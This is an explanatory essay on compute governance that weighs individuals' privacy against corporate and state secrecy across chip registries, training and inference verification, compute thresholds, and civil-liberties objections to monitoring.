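# Personal privacy versus corporate and state confidentiality in compute governance

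## What compute oversight looks at, and whose secrets it touches

Compute governance uses computing hardware, or knowledge about that hardware, to make and enforce rules on artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run an AI system, which specialists measure in chips, chip-hours or single arithmetic operations (FLOP). The field includes export controls on chips, duties to report very large computing jobs, and inspection schemes for proposed treaties. Hardware appeals to rule-makers because they can find and count it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts chips, which are physical objects that very few companies can make, with data, algorithms and finished models, which are easy to copy and share.

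Advocates often add that the approach is friendly to privacy because it concerns large data centers and ignores people's own devices, but this is true only of individuals' privacy. Most of the information inside a large data center belongs to companies, and some belongs to governments, so a scheme that never affects private citizens could still show a competitor how to build a model or let a rival state see what an army is computing. Even careful writers use "privacy" for both personal information and the secrets of companies and states. Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy and leaks of "sensitive strategic and commercial information" as separate risks, yet they call a way of checking the jobs that data centers run "privacy-preserving workload monitoring", although most of those jobs are company business.

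*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American policy institute RAND, uses clearer terms. A footnote defines "confidentiality-preserving" as protecting corporate intellectual property, state secrets and the privacy of individuals whose sensitive data is in AI datasets. "Privacy-preserving" refers only to protecting those individuals' privacy.

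### Chips, data centers and the work inside them

An AI chip is a high-end data-center processor for AI work, unlike the chips in phones, laptops and gaming computers. Analysts usually compare AI chips by converting them into "H100 equivalents", based on Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware, defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings that run such chips and share an owner or operator. It generally counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one site.

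The chips do two sorts of work, training and inference. Training produces a model by processing a vast body of text, images or other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, such as a chatbot user's question. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between inference, which served around one billion users, and research and training. Training work contains a company's methods and the data it collected, while inference work contains whatever users typed, so a data center that hosts both can hold the secrets of the company and its users.

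A rough calculation shows why the largest jobs leave a physical trace. The biggest training run on Epoch AI's list of known runs is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. (Newer models may have taken more. Developers seldom publish the number, and it is one of the facts that oversight would bring out.) According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 chips in March 2025 and a theoretical peak of 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. The same paper assumes that real training jobs achieve about 40% of the peak. On those figures the run would take

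5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 2 × 10²⁰) ≈ 6.3 million seconds,

or some 72 days on the whole cluster. One chip working alone would need about 40,000 years.

Machines in such numbers need a lot of electricity and very large buildings. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the successor in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts. The 99 sites in its database have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads, while New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. Epoch AI finds and measures the sites from satellite images and building permits. As of September 2026, its *AI data centers* page put the database's coverage at an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI has also estimated that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes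 such images as one way to verify future AI agreements.

A patient outsider can therefore learn the location, size and power supply of many large data centers, and often the owner's name, without asking anyone. Baker and colleagues caution that knowing where a data center is remains far from knowing what its chips are running, which is what most of the secrets concern.

Their proposals apply only to large-scale work, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. They suggest that the threshold could be higher, perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips, because the leading developers already work near that scale.

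### Three kinds of secret

Personal data is information about an identifiable person. In AI computing it includes people's conversations with a model, the documents they upload, their account details, and any names and life stories in the training data. AI companies and cloud providers hold this data, but the privacy interest belongs to the person it describes. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and state laws such as the California Consumer Privacy Act limit what those companies may do with it. The European regulation protects natural persons, so a firm cannot use it to keep its own plans secret. It also permits a company to hand over data when European or national law requires it, so privacy law constrains an oversight statute but does not rule one out.

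A trade secret is business information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights are the obvious example, but training methods, the mix of training data, customer lists and plans for the next model can also qualify. The secrets may belong to the developer, the cloud provider or the chip maker. For example, one open problem listed by Baker and colleagues is how to scan a chip's physical layout and compare it with the declared design, which would require access to that design. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue people who wrongfully take or disclose such information, and an EU directive of the same year gives similar rights. Unlike a patent, a trade secret loses its protection once it becomes public, so a company that files one with a regulator relies on the regulator to keep it secret. American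 law offers some safeguards by making unauthorized disclosure by a federal official a crime and by exempting confidential business information from freedom-of-information requests.

State secrets are facts that a government withholds for military, intelligence or diplomatic reasons. They could include which models an intelligence agency runs, what it runs them on, and how much computing power an army has in reserve. American presidents set the classification rules by executive order, and the Espionage Act of 1917 punishes people who disclose national defense information. China has its Law on Guarding State Secrets. These laws work on a government's own officials, contractors and residents, but they are of little use against a foreign inspector who has gone home. Under a treaty, the protection therefore has to come from the treaty's terms or the design of the check.

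A single data center can hold corporate, personal and state secrets. Amazon owns a very large data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. An inspector with unlimited access there could learn about Amazon's custom chips and site layout, and about Anthropic's model weights and code. If the site was serving customers at the time, the inspector could also read their conversations, some of which might be official business if one of the customers was a government agency.

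The harm a disclosure does depends on who receives the information. Baker and colleagues use two terms from computer security, "Prover" for the party that must show it kept a rule and "Verifier" for the party that checks. Under a domestic law, the Prover is normally a company and the Verifier an agency of its own government. Under a treaty, the Prover is a state, which answers for the companies on its territory as well as for itself, and the Verifier may be a rival state or an international body. An American developer that reports its training plans to an American agency risks a leak, but showing the same plans to Chinese inspectors would itself disclose them to a rival state.

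### What each measure exposes

Oversight proposals differ greatly in how far they reach into a data center. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips and mandatory reporting of training compute by developers and cloud providers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count chips and install security cameras, chips that report their own location, and a data center trusted by both sides, where a checker could rerun declared jobs. Baker and colleagues add network taps, power sensors and interviews with staff. The table lists what each measure would show a checker if nothing shielded the information.

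| Measure | What happens | What the checker learns | Whose secret that is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Makers and owners record who holds each AI chip | How many chips each owner has, of what type, and how fast the stock grows | Trade secret of the owner; state secret if an agency owns the chips |
| Reporting of training runs | Developers or cloud providers report jobs above a set size | That a large model is on the way, who is building it and with how much compute | Trade secret of the developer; state secret if the model is for military use |
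| Customer identification | A cloud provider establishes who is renting its computers | The renter's identity and often the amount rented | Personal data of an individual renter; trade secret of the provider and of business customers; state secret if an agency rents discreetly |
| Chip location checks | A chip answers signals from servers at known places, and the delay limits how far away it can be | The chip's general whereabouts | Little at a well-known commercial site; state secret at a hidden or military one |
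| Power sensors | Meters record the electricity that chips draw | When the chips work, how hard, and perhaps on what type of job | Trade secret of the developer; state secret at government sites |
| Network sensors | A device copies the data that passes between chips | Potentially the code, the weights, the training data and users' requests | All three kinds |
| Re-execution | A checker runs a sample of declared work again and compares the results | The code, data and model behind the sample | Trade secret of the developer; personal data in training sets or requests; state secret if the job is a government's |
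| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit, count chips and install cameras | Equipment, layout, security arrangements, who works there | Trade secret of the operator; state secret at government sites; personal data of staff |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors question employees | Anything the employees know, including unannounced projects | Trade secret of the employer; state secret if staff do government work; personal data of those questioned |

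Several of the entries depend on how the oversight is designed. A location check can be coarse, and Scher and Thiergart list as an advantage of on-chip methods that they might reveal only a general location. Baker and colleagues want the output of network taps and power sensors to be analyzed confidentially, so that no human checker reads the raw data. Much of the equipment for this either does not exist yet or has not been tested against someone determined to cheat.

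For now, the available measures rely on human observation. Scher and Thiergart say that physical inspections could begin immediately, and that giving inspectors more access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Baker and colleagues likewise find that whistleblower programs and interviews are the closest to ready of their options, while hardware-based methods will probably remain open to circumvention until research advances considerably. A government that wanted verification soon would have to accept more exposure than one that could wait for better technology.

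Nearly every row of the table involves trade secrets. Personal data is involved when the checker sees the content of the work, as with a network tap, or deals with people directly, as in an interview. A registry of chips contains almost no information about anyone's private life. The number of rows is a poor measure of harm, though. The number of chips a cloud company bought last quarter is commercially sensitive, but outside analysts already estimate it. A single copy of a leading model's weights could be worth more to a thief than all the registry entries together.

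### Who owns the computers

Ownership gives a first idea of whose secrets are in the data centers. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about a quarter of the total to Google alone, equivalent to about five million H100 chips. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and computing rented abroad.

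According to Epoch AI, the remainder belongs to a range of owners, including smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave, businesses that buy their own machines (sometimes for data privacy), research bodies such as the US national laboratories, and "sovereign AI" projects. "Sovereign AI" is Nvidia's term for investments that governments outside the United States support or arrange. These projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of them. The figure for China likewise covers purchases by Chinese companies and does not measure state ownership.

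*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which draws on a different and less complete dataset, found that companies owned about 80% of AI supercomputer performance in 2025. Governments and universities together owned about 15%, down from about 60% in 2019, and shared projects made up the rest. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the systems that meet its definition, so its percentages can't be combined with the 71% above. The paper argues that the shift toward companies is real and may be even larger than it looks, because public bodies publish more about their machines. That reasoning holds for universities and civilian laboratories but is weaker for intelligence agencies, whose computers may not appear on any public list.

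A small share of the hardware can run a large share of the sensitive work. El Capitan, the largest public system in that dataset, had 22% of the performance of Colossus, and it is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons.

Governments also work on machines they do not own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that they can use many private systems through cloud services. In December 2022 the US Department of Defense awarded cloud contracts with a shared ceiling of $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, four of the five hyperscalers, for work at every level of classification. The classified work runs in separate, secured facilities. A treaty could exempt these facilities, but then the other side would have to rely on the host's account of what the chips inside were doing.

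The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing, so a rule that binds the owner of a data center can expose the secrets of a tenant who may have had no say in it. The best-known AI developers also use only a minority of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million H100 equivalents. The median estimates for the five leading developers at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million, or roughly 30%. Much of the rest is used to recommend posts and advertisements at companies such as Meta and Google, or to serve other cloud customers. Schemes like the one Baker and colleagues propose work by accounting for all large-scale use of AI chips. To show that no forbidden training run is concealed among the advertising systems, someone has to check those systems,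 which are among their owners' most profitable secrets.

Baker and colleagues suggest, based on earlier international agreements, that verification has had to avoid leaks that endanger security and, to a lesser extent, leaks of trade secrets. Their ranking leaves out individuals, but it concerns agreements between states. Under a domestic reporting rule the Prover is a company, and the order could well be different. The party with the most to lose may also be the one least able to object, since a cloud company can hire lobbyists and a defense ministry can veto a treaty, while the users of a chatbot may never learn that anyone inspected it. This leaves two questions that may have different answers. Who stands to lose when someone checks large-scale computing: the people whose data passes through it, the companies that own and rent it, or the states that depend on it? And which of those losses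 leads companies to fight a rule, or governments to refuse a treaty?

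## The view that oversight of large-scale compute spares individuals

Some advocates hold that individuals lose almost nothing when a government checks large-scale computing, because no household owns the machines needed to train a leading model and the checks can exclude personal devices. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) presents a detailed monitoring design with that exclusion. A year later, Sastry and colleagues put the same exclusion first among their proposed guardrails for compute governance.

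### Where the line runs

Shavit proposed a way for governments to confirm that nobody had used large numbers of AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules. Chips would occasionally record traces of the models they were training, data-center operators would keep records of each run, and an international consortium would maintain a directory of who owns which chips. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check the traces against the records.

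The design covers only AI chips, which differ from gaming processors such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 in how fast they exchange data with one another. A large training run splits the work across thousands of chips that must constantly share results, so chips with slow links spend much of their time waiting. Gaming cards can train small models and run finished ones, but Shavit judged that they could not do the largest training runs without a heavy loss of efficiency.

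Leaving out personal computers creates gaps, which Shavit accepts. A small model trained at home could guide a terrorist's drone, and anyone who obtains a copy of a large model can run it unnoticed on gaming hardware. To stop such uses through hardware, a government would have to police citizens' use of their personal computers, which Shavit calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". The proposal therefore focuses on the creation of the most dangerous models and leaves their misuse to other laws. Shavit also sees the gap as a safeguard, because an authoritarian government has less room to abuse a system that cannot prevent small-scale training. This limit is harder to remove than a legal exemption, which the next government can repeal, but a determined government could still require the same recording features in consumer chips.

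However, whether a job is monitored depends on the kind of chip it runs on, not on its size. Inspectors cannot tell from one chip's trace whether a job was large or small, so Shavit would have operators keep records of every training run on any chip that inspectors might sample. A student who rents a single H100 for a weekend to train a small model would therefore be covered, though the contents of the record would be hidden from inspectors. Shavit leaves it to future research to find better ways of proving that a job was small. The few private individuals who buy data-center chips would be exempt only as long as they hold a small fraction of the total.

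### The scarcity of AI chips and the price of a large run

Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from the controls. They estimated that data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

AI chips' share of all chips has grown since 2022. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* estimates that manufacturers will make about 20 million AI chips in 2026, and puts sales of all chips in 2025 at 1.05 trillion. That is roughly 1 in 50,000, or 0.002%; Deloitte's figure of 0.2% is an arithmetic error. The shipments that Epoch AI lists for the first three quarters of 2025 total more than seven million AI chips, or around 1 in 100,000 at that year's rate of sales. These sources count AI chips somewhat differently, so the comparison with 2022 is loose. Even after an eightfold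 rise, the controls leave out practically every chip in the world.

There is no direct update for the high-end figure. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of the silicon wafers made with the most advanced processes in 2025. Their share of chips is far lower, because a wafer yields only about 20 large AI chips but hundreds of phone processors. The same four companies used more than 90% of the packaging that joins processor and memory into one unit, and more than 90% of the fast memory itself. A chip registry that began at the packaging plants would therefore cover hardly any consumer goods.

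Before governments create such a registry, Sastry and colleagues want them to settle what privacy interests it might infringe, how an oppressive regime could misuse it and whether small buyers could be exempt. They also point out that states already track many private transactions. An American business, for example, must report any cash payment above $10,000. Epoch AI values a single B200, one of Nvidia's recent AI chips, at $37,000, so a registry entry would be comparable to reports the law already requires for smaller sums.

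Their argument from price concerns the American executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It called for KYC rules, under which cloud providers must identify foreign customers who rent enough compute for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues wrote that so much computing would cost at least $100 million, and that only large companies, and no consumer, university lab or start-up, would operate at that level. Their supporting calculation is actually for GPT-4, at a fifth of that size. It assumes that an H100 performs 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at its peak and that training achieves 30% of the peak. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes

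10²⁶ ÷ (0.3 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹¹ seconds

of work by one chip, or about 94 million chip-hours. At their price of $5.60 an hour the bill is some $520 million, so they understated their own case.

Chip rental prices have since fallen. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a chip-market research firm, lists $2.82 an hour for an H100 and $3.68 for a B200 in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so the B200 is cheaper for the same work.

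| Chip and hourly rent | Run of 10²⁶ operations | Run of 10²³ operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at $5.60 (2023) | $520 million | $520,000 |
| H100 at $2.82 (2026) | $260 million | $260,000 |
| B200 at $3.68 (2026) | $140 million | $140,000 |

Prices are no longer falling steadily. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and customers struggled to find even 64 chips. At the top end, xAI's Colossus had $7 billion worth of hardware in March 2025 and, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, needed as much power as 250,000 households. xAI was less than two years old at the time, so the remark about start-ups no longer holds, but the one about consumers does.

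This view holds only for the higher threshold. The same executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequence data, because such models might help someone design a biological weapon. A run of that size costs $140,000, as the last column of the table shows, which a university lab, a small company or a well-off enthusiast can afford. Whether a compute rule spares individuals therefore depends on the threshold its drafters choose, and a threshold that spares individuals today will cover more of them as computing gets cheaper.

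For now, an overseer loses little coverage by leaving out personal devices. Deloitte predicts that most AI computation in 2026 will take place in large data centers or on companies' own servers rather than on the devices people carry.

### Why other targets reach more people

The case for monitoring compute rests partly on the drawbacks of monitoring anything else. Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI on how easily an outsider can detect, withhold and measure them, and on how few suppliers control them. They rate compute high on all four properties and no other input high on any. They were asking what governments can control, but their answer also bears on privacy, because anything that people can copy at no cost ends up in many places, and a government that wants to find every copy has to look in all of them.

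Much training data comes from the public internet, and a copy on a laptop looks like any other file. To keep a dangerous dataset from someone who breaks the rules, officials would have to decide which data is dangerous, find out who has downloaded it and search those people's drives. The suspects would include anyone with an internet connection and some storage. A chip, by contrast, is in one place and does one owner's work at a time.

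Software is no easier to contain. Researchers publish training methods as papers and code, and no authority can recall a paper once people have downloaded it. Sastry and colleagues cite the American government's failed attempt to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Seriously controlling AI methods would mean vetting research before publication and inspecting programmers' computers afterwards, which would burden free speech as well as privacy.

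Tracking researchers involves fewer people but intrudes on each of them more. To judge what a scientist could build, an official would need to know where that person works, with whom, and on what ideas. Sastry and colleagues say that privacy and the freedoms of thought and association rightly limit such oversight, apart from accepted (if sometimes contentious) measures such as visa decisions. They also doubt that it would work, since citation counts and similar scores are poor measures of talent. There are only tens of leading AI developers, so watching their data centers involves far fewer parties than watching everyone who might work for them.

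Monitoring users would affect the most people. Running one copy of a leading model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, and smaller models run on a phone. Once the weights are public or stolen, copies can be anywhere. To catch every harmful use, an authority would have to see what each person was doing with each copy. Shavit rejects this kind of policing of personal computers.

This comparison somewhat overstates how intrusive the alternatives are, because it assumes governments would enforce them exhaustively, and few laws are enforced that way. A safety rule for chatbots can bind the companies that sell them without anyone watching the customers, just as a rule on car brakes binds the manufacturer. Sastry and colleagues know this, and expect governments to regulate the sale and use of AI in any case. They also want control over development because rules for sellers don't cover stolen models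 or dangerous ones that developers use only in-house. Compute oversight would therefore add to the other rules. It may well be the least intrusive way to gain that extra assurance, but it would not remove any intrusion those rules cause.

### What the claim offers companies and governments

Oversight that spares individuals may still burden companies and governments, and Sastry and colleagues never claim that this burden will be light. Most of their examples of threats to personal privacy in large computing clusters are about organizations. They mention cloud customers who fear that the provider will steal their intellectual property, military data centers that may be "particularly sensitive to disclosure", and spies in the chip supply chain. In a footnote to the same passage, meant to reassure consumers, they note that most of their proposals for greater visibility are aimed at corporate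 developers rather than consumers, though a developer could read this as a warning.

Sastry and colleagues are blunter about commercial and strategic leaks. AI companies have grown more secretive about how they make their models, and share some details with only a few of their own employees. A competitor or rival state that learned how much compute went into a model would know how much it must spend to match it. A regulator that collected such facts from every leading developer would become a "uniquely attractive target" for espionage. Staff who left the regulator for a company or another country would take their knowledge with them. Sastry and colleagues conclude that mandatory reporting could defeat its own purpose by helping dangerous capabilities to spread. Cloud providers have a similar worry about sharing the location, capacity and operation of their data centers, since each new person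 with access gives attackers another way in.

The proposed guardrails reflect this difference by excluding individuals from the rules entirely, while companies would remain covered but get safeguards on how officials treat their information. These include secure channels, limits on what a regulator may ask for and who may see it, and a right to go to court. Sastry and colleagues would put these protections in statute where possible, and add inspectors general, consumer advocates inside the regulator and public reports on its work. They also want regulators to review the thresholds at least once a year. Regulators could then raise a threshold that has become too strict, or lower one that has become too lax and so bring smaller users under the rules.

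In one passage they come close to a broader promise, suggesting that KYC checks could preserve privacy "for compute providers and consumers" by relying on facts that providers already have, such as the type of chips rented and the hours used. Providers would have nothing new to collect, but the government would still receive information about the customer's usage. Elsewhere in the same work, they describe reports on large-scale usage as commercially and strategically sensitive.

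Shavit drops the qualification more openly, promising in the abstract that the system "maintains the privacy and confidentiality" of developers' models, data and training settings. The detailed discussion is more guarded. It lists a low risk of leaks as a requirement for a practical system, and the checks depend on neutral computing clusters that both sides trust, which Shavit expects to be hard to maintain. Shavit also doesn't promise that compliance will be cheap, and notes that companies would accept a 1% addition to the cost of training much more readily than a 20% one. On a $140 million run, those additions would be $1.4 million and $28 million.

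Shavit presents the whole design as a set of open technical problems, and says that if they prove unsolvable, the design will have to change or offer weaker guarantees. The confidentiality promised to data center owners depends on solving these problems. The exemption for personal devices would remain even if they went unsolved, because it depends only on which chips the system covers.

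## The view that individuals' privacy is at stake as well

Critics of compute governance doubt that an exemption for personal devices would last. In mid-2023, Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard each set out the civil-liberties case, and both feared that governments would end up monitoring ordinary people's computers. Newer plans raise another privacy problem, inside data centers. They involve checking the answers that AI models give to users, which may require seeing the users' questions as well.

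### The civil-liberties objection

Thierer, a policy analyst, wrote *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) for the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank. In it, Thierer mainly criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had listed surveillance among the ways to contain very dangerous technologies. Thierer notes that others had suggested a system for tracking computing, with back doors that would let governments access data. Thierer argues that such a system might not prevent a catastrophe but could lead to "highly repressive state controls on communications, individual movement and other activities". Thierer compares the idea to a 1990s proposal by American defense officials to require back doors in encrypted systems.

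Thierer also expects surveillance to reach harmless projects. Good and bad robots rely on the same science, so officials would have to follow scientists' work in real time and judge every use it might have. Researchers might then abandon useful projects for fear of officials' disapproval or of losing their intellectual property and trade secrets, so his civil-liberties argument is also partly about commercial secrets. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports Thierer's view that it would take "Orwellian" surveillance to stop developers from training leading models without permission.

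Much of this applies better to Bostrom's ideas than to compute governance. Watching all scientific work is a far larger undertaking than counting AI chips, and Shavit excludes home computers, as do Sastry and colleagues. In *Do We Need Global Government to Address AI Risk?* (2023), a short summary of the study, Thierer partly answers this objection by saying that Bostrom's ideas had begun to influence the regulations others were proposing.

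Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, attacks the exemption in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Howard quotes Shavit's remark that policing people's personal computers would be unacceptable, and replies that "such rules would be required for centralization and control to be effective", because people can connect their computers over the internet and train a large model together. Howard points to Folding@Home, a project to which volunteers lent their idle computers, and to a start-up designing a home training machine that draws no more power than an electric car charger. If such machines can train large models, a government that wants its rule to be effective must eventually drop the exemption.

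In 2023 this was mostly a prediction, because home computers exchange data far too slowly for the usual way of training large models. Methods have improved since. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained as about 20 parallel copies that exchanged heavily compressed updates. A leading developer's training run would need thousands of such copies, and nobody has shown that the method works at that scale.

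Howard's conclusion also depends on what the rule is for. A government that wants to stop every dangerous training run can't ignore home computers, but Shavit wanted only to catch the largest runs. Howard would rather regulate how people use AI, for example by making them disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure. That would leave most computers alone, but the government would get no warning of a dangerous model before someone used it.

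Distrust of governments underlies both arguments, and a 2026 dispute provided a new example of it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute was not about monitoring compute, but the same government would hold the records of any American monitoring scheme.

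### Why checks are moving to inference

Early proposals such as Shavit's concentrated on training. But the same chips can train a model or serve its users, and the tools to tell the two apart are not ready. A treaty that paused training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites, as the blogger David (in Somerville) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026). Hundreds of millions of people would lose services they use, and companies would lose the income from those services.

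*Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) defines inference-only verification as a way to establish that monitored compute does nothing except inference from permitted models. Data centers could then keep answering users while training stopped. The best-known proposal is "Plan A", which the AI Futures Project set out in *AI 2040* in July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which they delay until 2040. According to Lui, the plan starts with inference-only checks and leaves verified training for later. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that engineers have started to build equipment for checking data centers.

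Inference also matters more to regulators than it used to. Rules based on training compute assume that a model's training largely determines what it can do. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that this assumption may be becoming less accurate as developers improve their models' results by using more compute on each answer. A regulator who looked only at training would miss part of what makes a system capable.

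### What a checker would have to store or rerun

The most direct check is re-execution. To rerun the job behind a declared answer, a checker needs the model's weights, the code, the user's exact prompt and the settings. If the answers match, the chips were probably doing what the company said. Small differences in the order of a chip's arithmetic can change an answer, so the company must either make its system exactly repeatable or record enough detail to reproduce each run. Baker and colleagues discuss this problem in one appendix and the storage of sensitive data for verification in another.

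A checker needs to rerun very little. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the checker reruns *n* at random, the chance of missing every false one is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 reruns if one record in 100 is false, and about 30,000 if one in 10,000 is.

Storage is a bigger problem, because the company can't know in advance which records the checker will pick. If each of OpenAI's billion or so users sent one request a day, and the checker could ask for anything from the past two weeks, the company would have to hold 14 billion requests so that the checker could rerun 30,000. The chance of the checker rerunning any particular request is about 1 in 470,000, but every request would stay in a store that thieves could break into and courts could order the company to open. AI companies already keep many conversations for their own purposes. The check would require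 them to keep conversations they would otherwise have deleted, and would give an outside party a reason to see some of them.

Ownership of the computer that does the rerunning also matters. If the company owns it, conversations stay where they were, but the checker is less sure which program ran. If the checker owns it, the company must worry about leaks. Suppose engineers could limit any leak to one kilobit a second. Stealing a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 250 years, while stealing a 1,000-word conversation would take about 48 seconds. A limit that protects the company's weights can therefore do little to protect its customers' conversations.

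Some governments might not use the equipment. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China instead give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Unless the terms excluded users' conversations, auditors could read them.

Other checks don't require users' conversations. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase a newly trained version of a model before anyone could copy it out. The author thinks this alone would probably make training infeasible with current methods, and guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it. Such checks would not affect users' privacy at all, if engineers can make them fast and complete enough.

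Lui considers inference-only verification useful but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into it. The alternative, training verification, would check that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations. Lui thinks this is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue. If inference checks are the only tools ready when a treaty comes, governments may have to choose between inspecting conversations and shutting data centers. Training checks would mainly cover developers' code and datasets, though these can also contain personal data, including users' past conversations.

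Training and inference also overlap. Developers now have models produce many practice answers, grade them, and train on the best. Producing those answers is inference done for the purpose of training. To tell whether answers went to customers or into the next model, a checker may have to read them or find out who asked for them.

### When less compute is enough

The other route to individuals is slower. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes *C*₀ operations today will take *C*₀ ÷ *r*ᵗ after *t* years. For a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations, the figures are:

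| Years from now | Threefold fall a year | Tenfold fall a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 10²¹ |

An H100 running at 40% of its peak does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At the threefold rate, the job after five years takes

4.1 × 10²³ ÷ (100 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10 million seconds

on 100 such chips, or roughly four months. At the spring 2026 rent of $2.82 an hour, that costs about $800,000. At the tenfold rate, a single chip finishes the job in 29 days for about $2,000.

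The threefold rate is close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance had halved about every eight months. The current rate is less certain. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) names it as the main source of uncertainty in the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much cutting research compute would slow AI progress.

The tenfold case is probably an extreme. Two common rules of thumb are that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), and that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per weight. A run of 10²⁶ operations then suits a model with about 900 billion weights, and a run of 10²¹ suits one with 3 billion. If those proportions hold, the small model would have to match one 300 times its size, which may be impossible.

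Even at the slower, threefold rate, people could eventually run the job at home. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly what a home car charger supplies. After five years at that rate, the server would need four years to finish the job, but after seven it would need only about five and a half months. Better chips would shorten both times.

Whether this threatens anyone's privacy depends on how a government writes its rule. Suppose a law forbids training any model that could seriously help with a biological weapon. To keep enforcing it through hardware, officials would have to lower the compute threshold every year, and would eventually be checking university labs, small companies and hobbyists. Howard's prediction fits this kind of law well.

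A rule can instead cover only the largest runs of its day, with a threshold that rises as leading developers use more compute. Hobbyists never come near that threshold, but older capabilities spread to anyone who can afford them, and society has to deal with them by other means. The rescinded American order took neither approach, because its threshold was fixed at 10²⁶ operations. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that California's AI safety law identifies the firms it covers by revenue as well as compute. A revenue test exempts private individuals however cheap computing becomes.

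A treaty meant to prevent a dangerous capability would be hard to keep current as the frontier moves. If small clusters can train dangerous systems, the treaty "loses much of its force", according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, a commentary on Plan A. The plan might even bring that about sooner, because it would make all AI research public, including methods that save compute. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, partly through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia. If the remaining 1.5% of chips also represents 1.5% of computing power, it comes to about 300,000 H100 equivalents out of a world total of about 20 million, enough to run 3,000 of the 100-chip jobs at once. Governments that found this intolerable would have to look for chips in premises much smaller than data centers.

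### Thresholds, hashes and exemptions

Defenders of compute oversight can answer that a high threshold, like the one Baker and colleagues suggest, protects individuals who own or rent a few chips. That protection lasts only while the threshold stays high, and it does not extend to chatbot users, whose messages go to some of the largest clusters in the world. Baker and colleagues include the mass deployment of leading models in their scope. They also warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information and centralize power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

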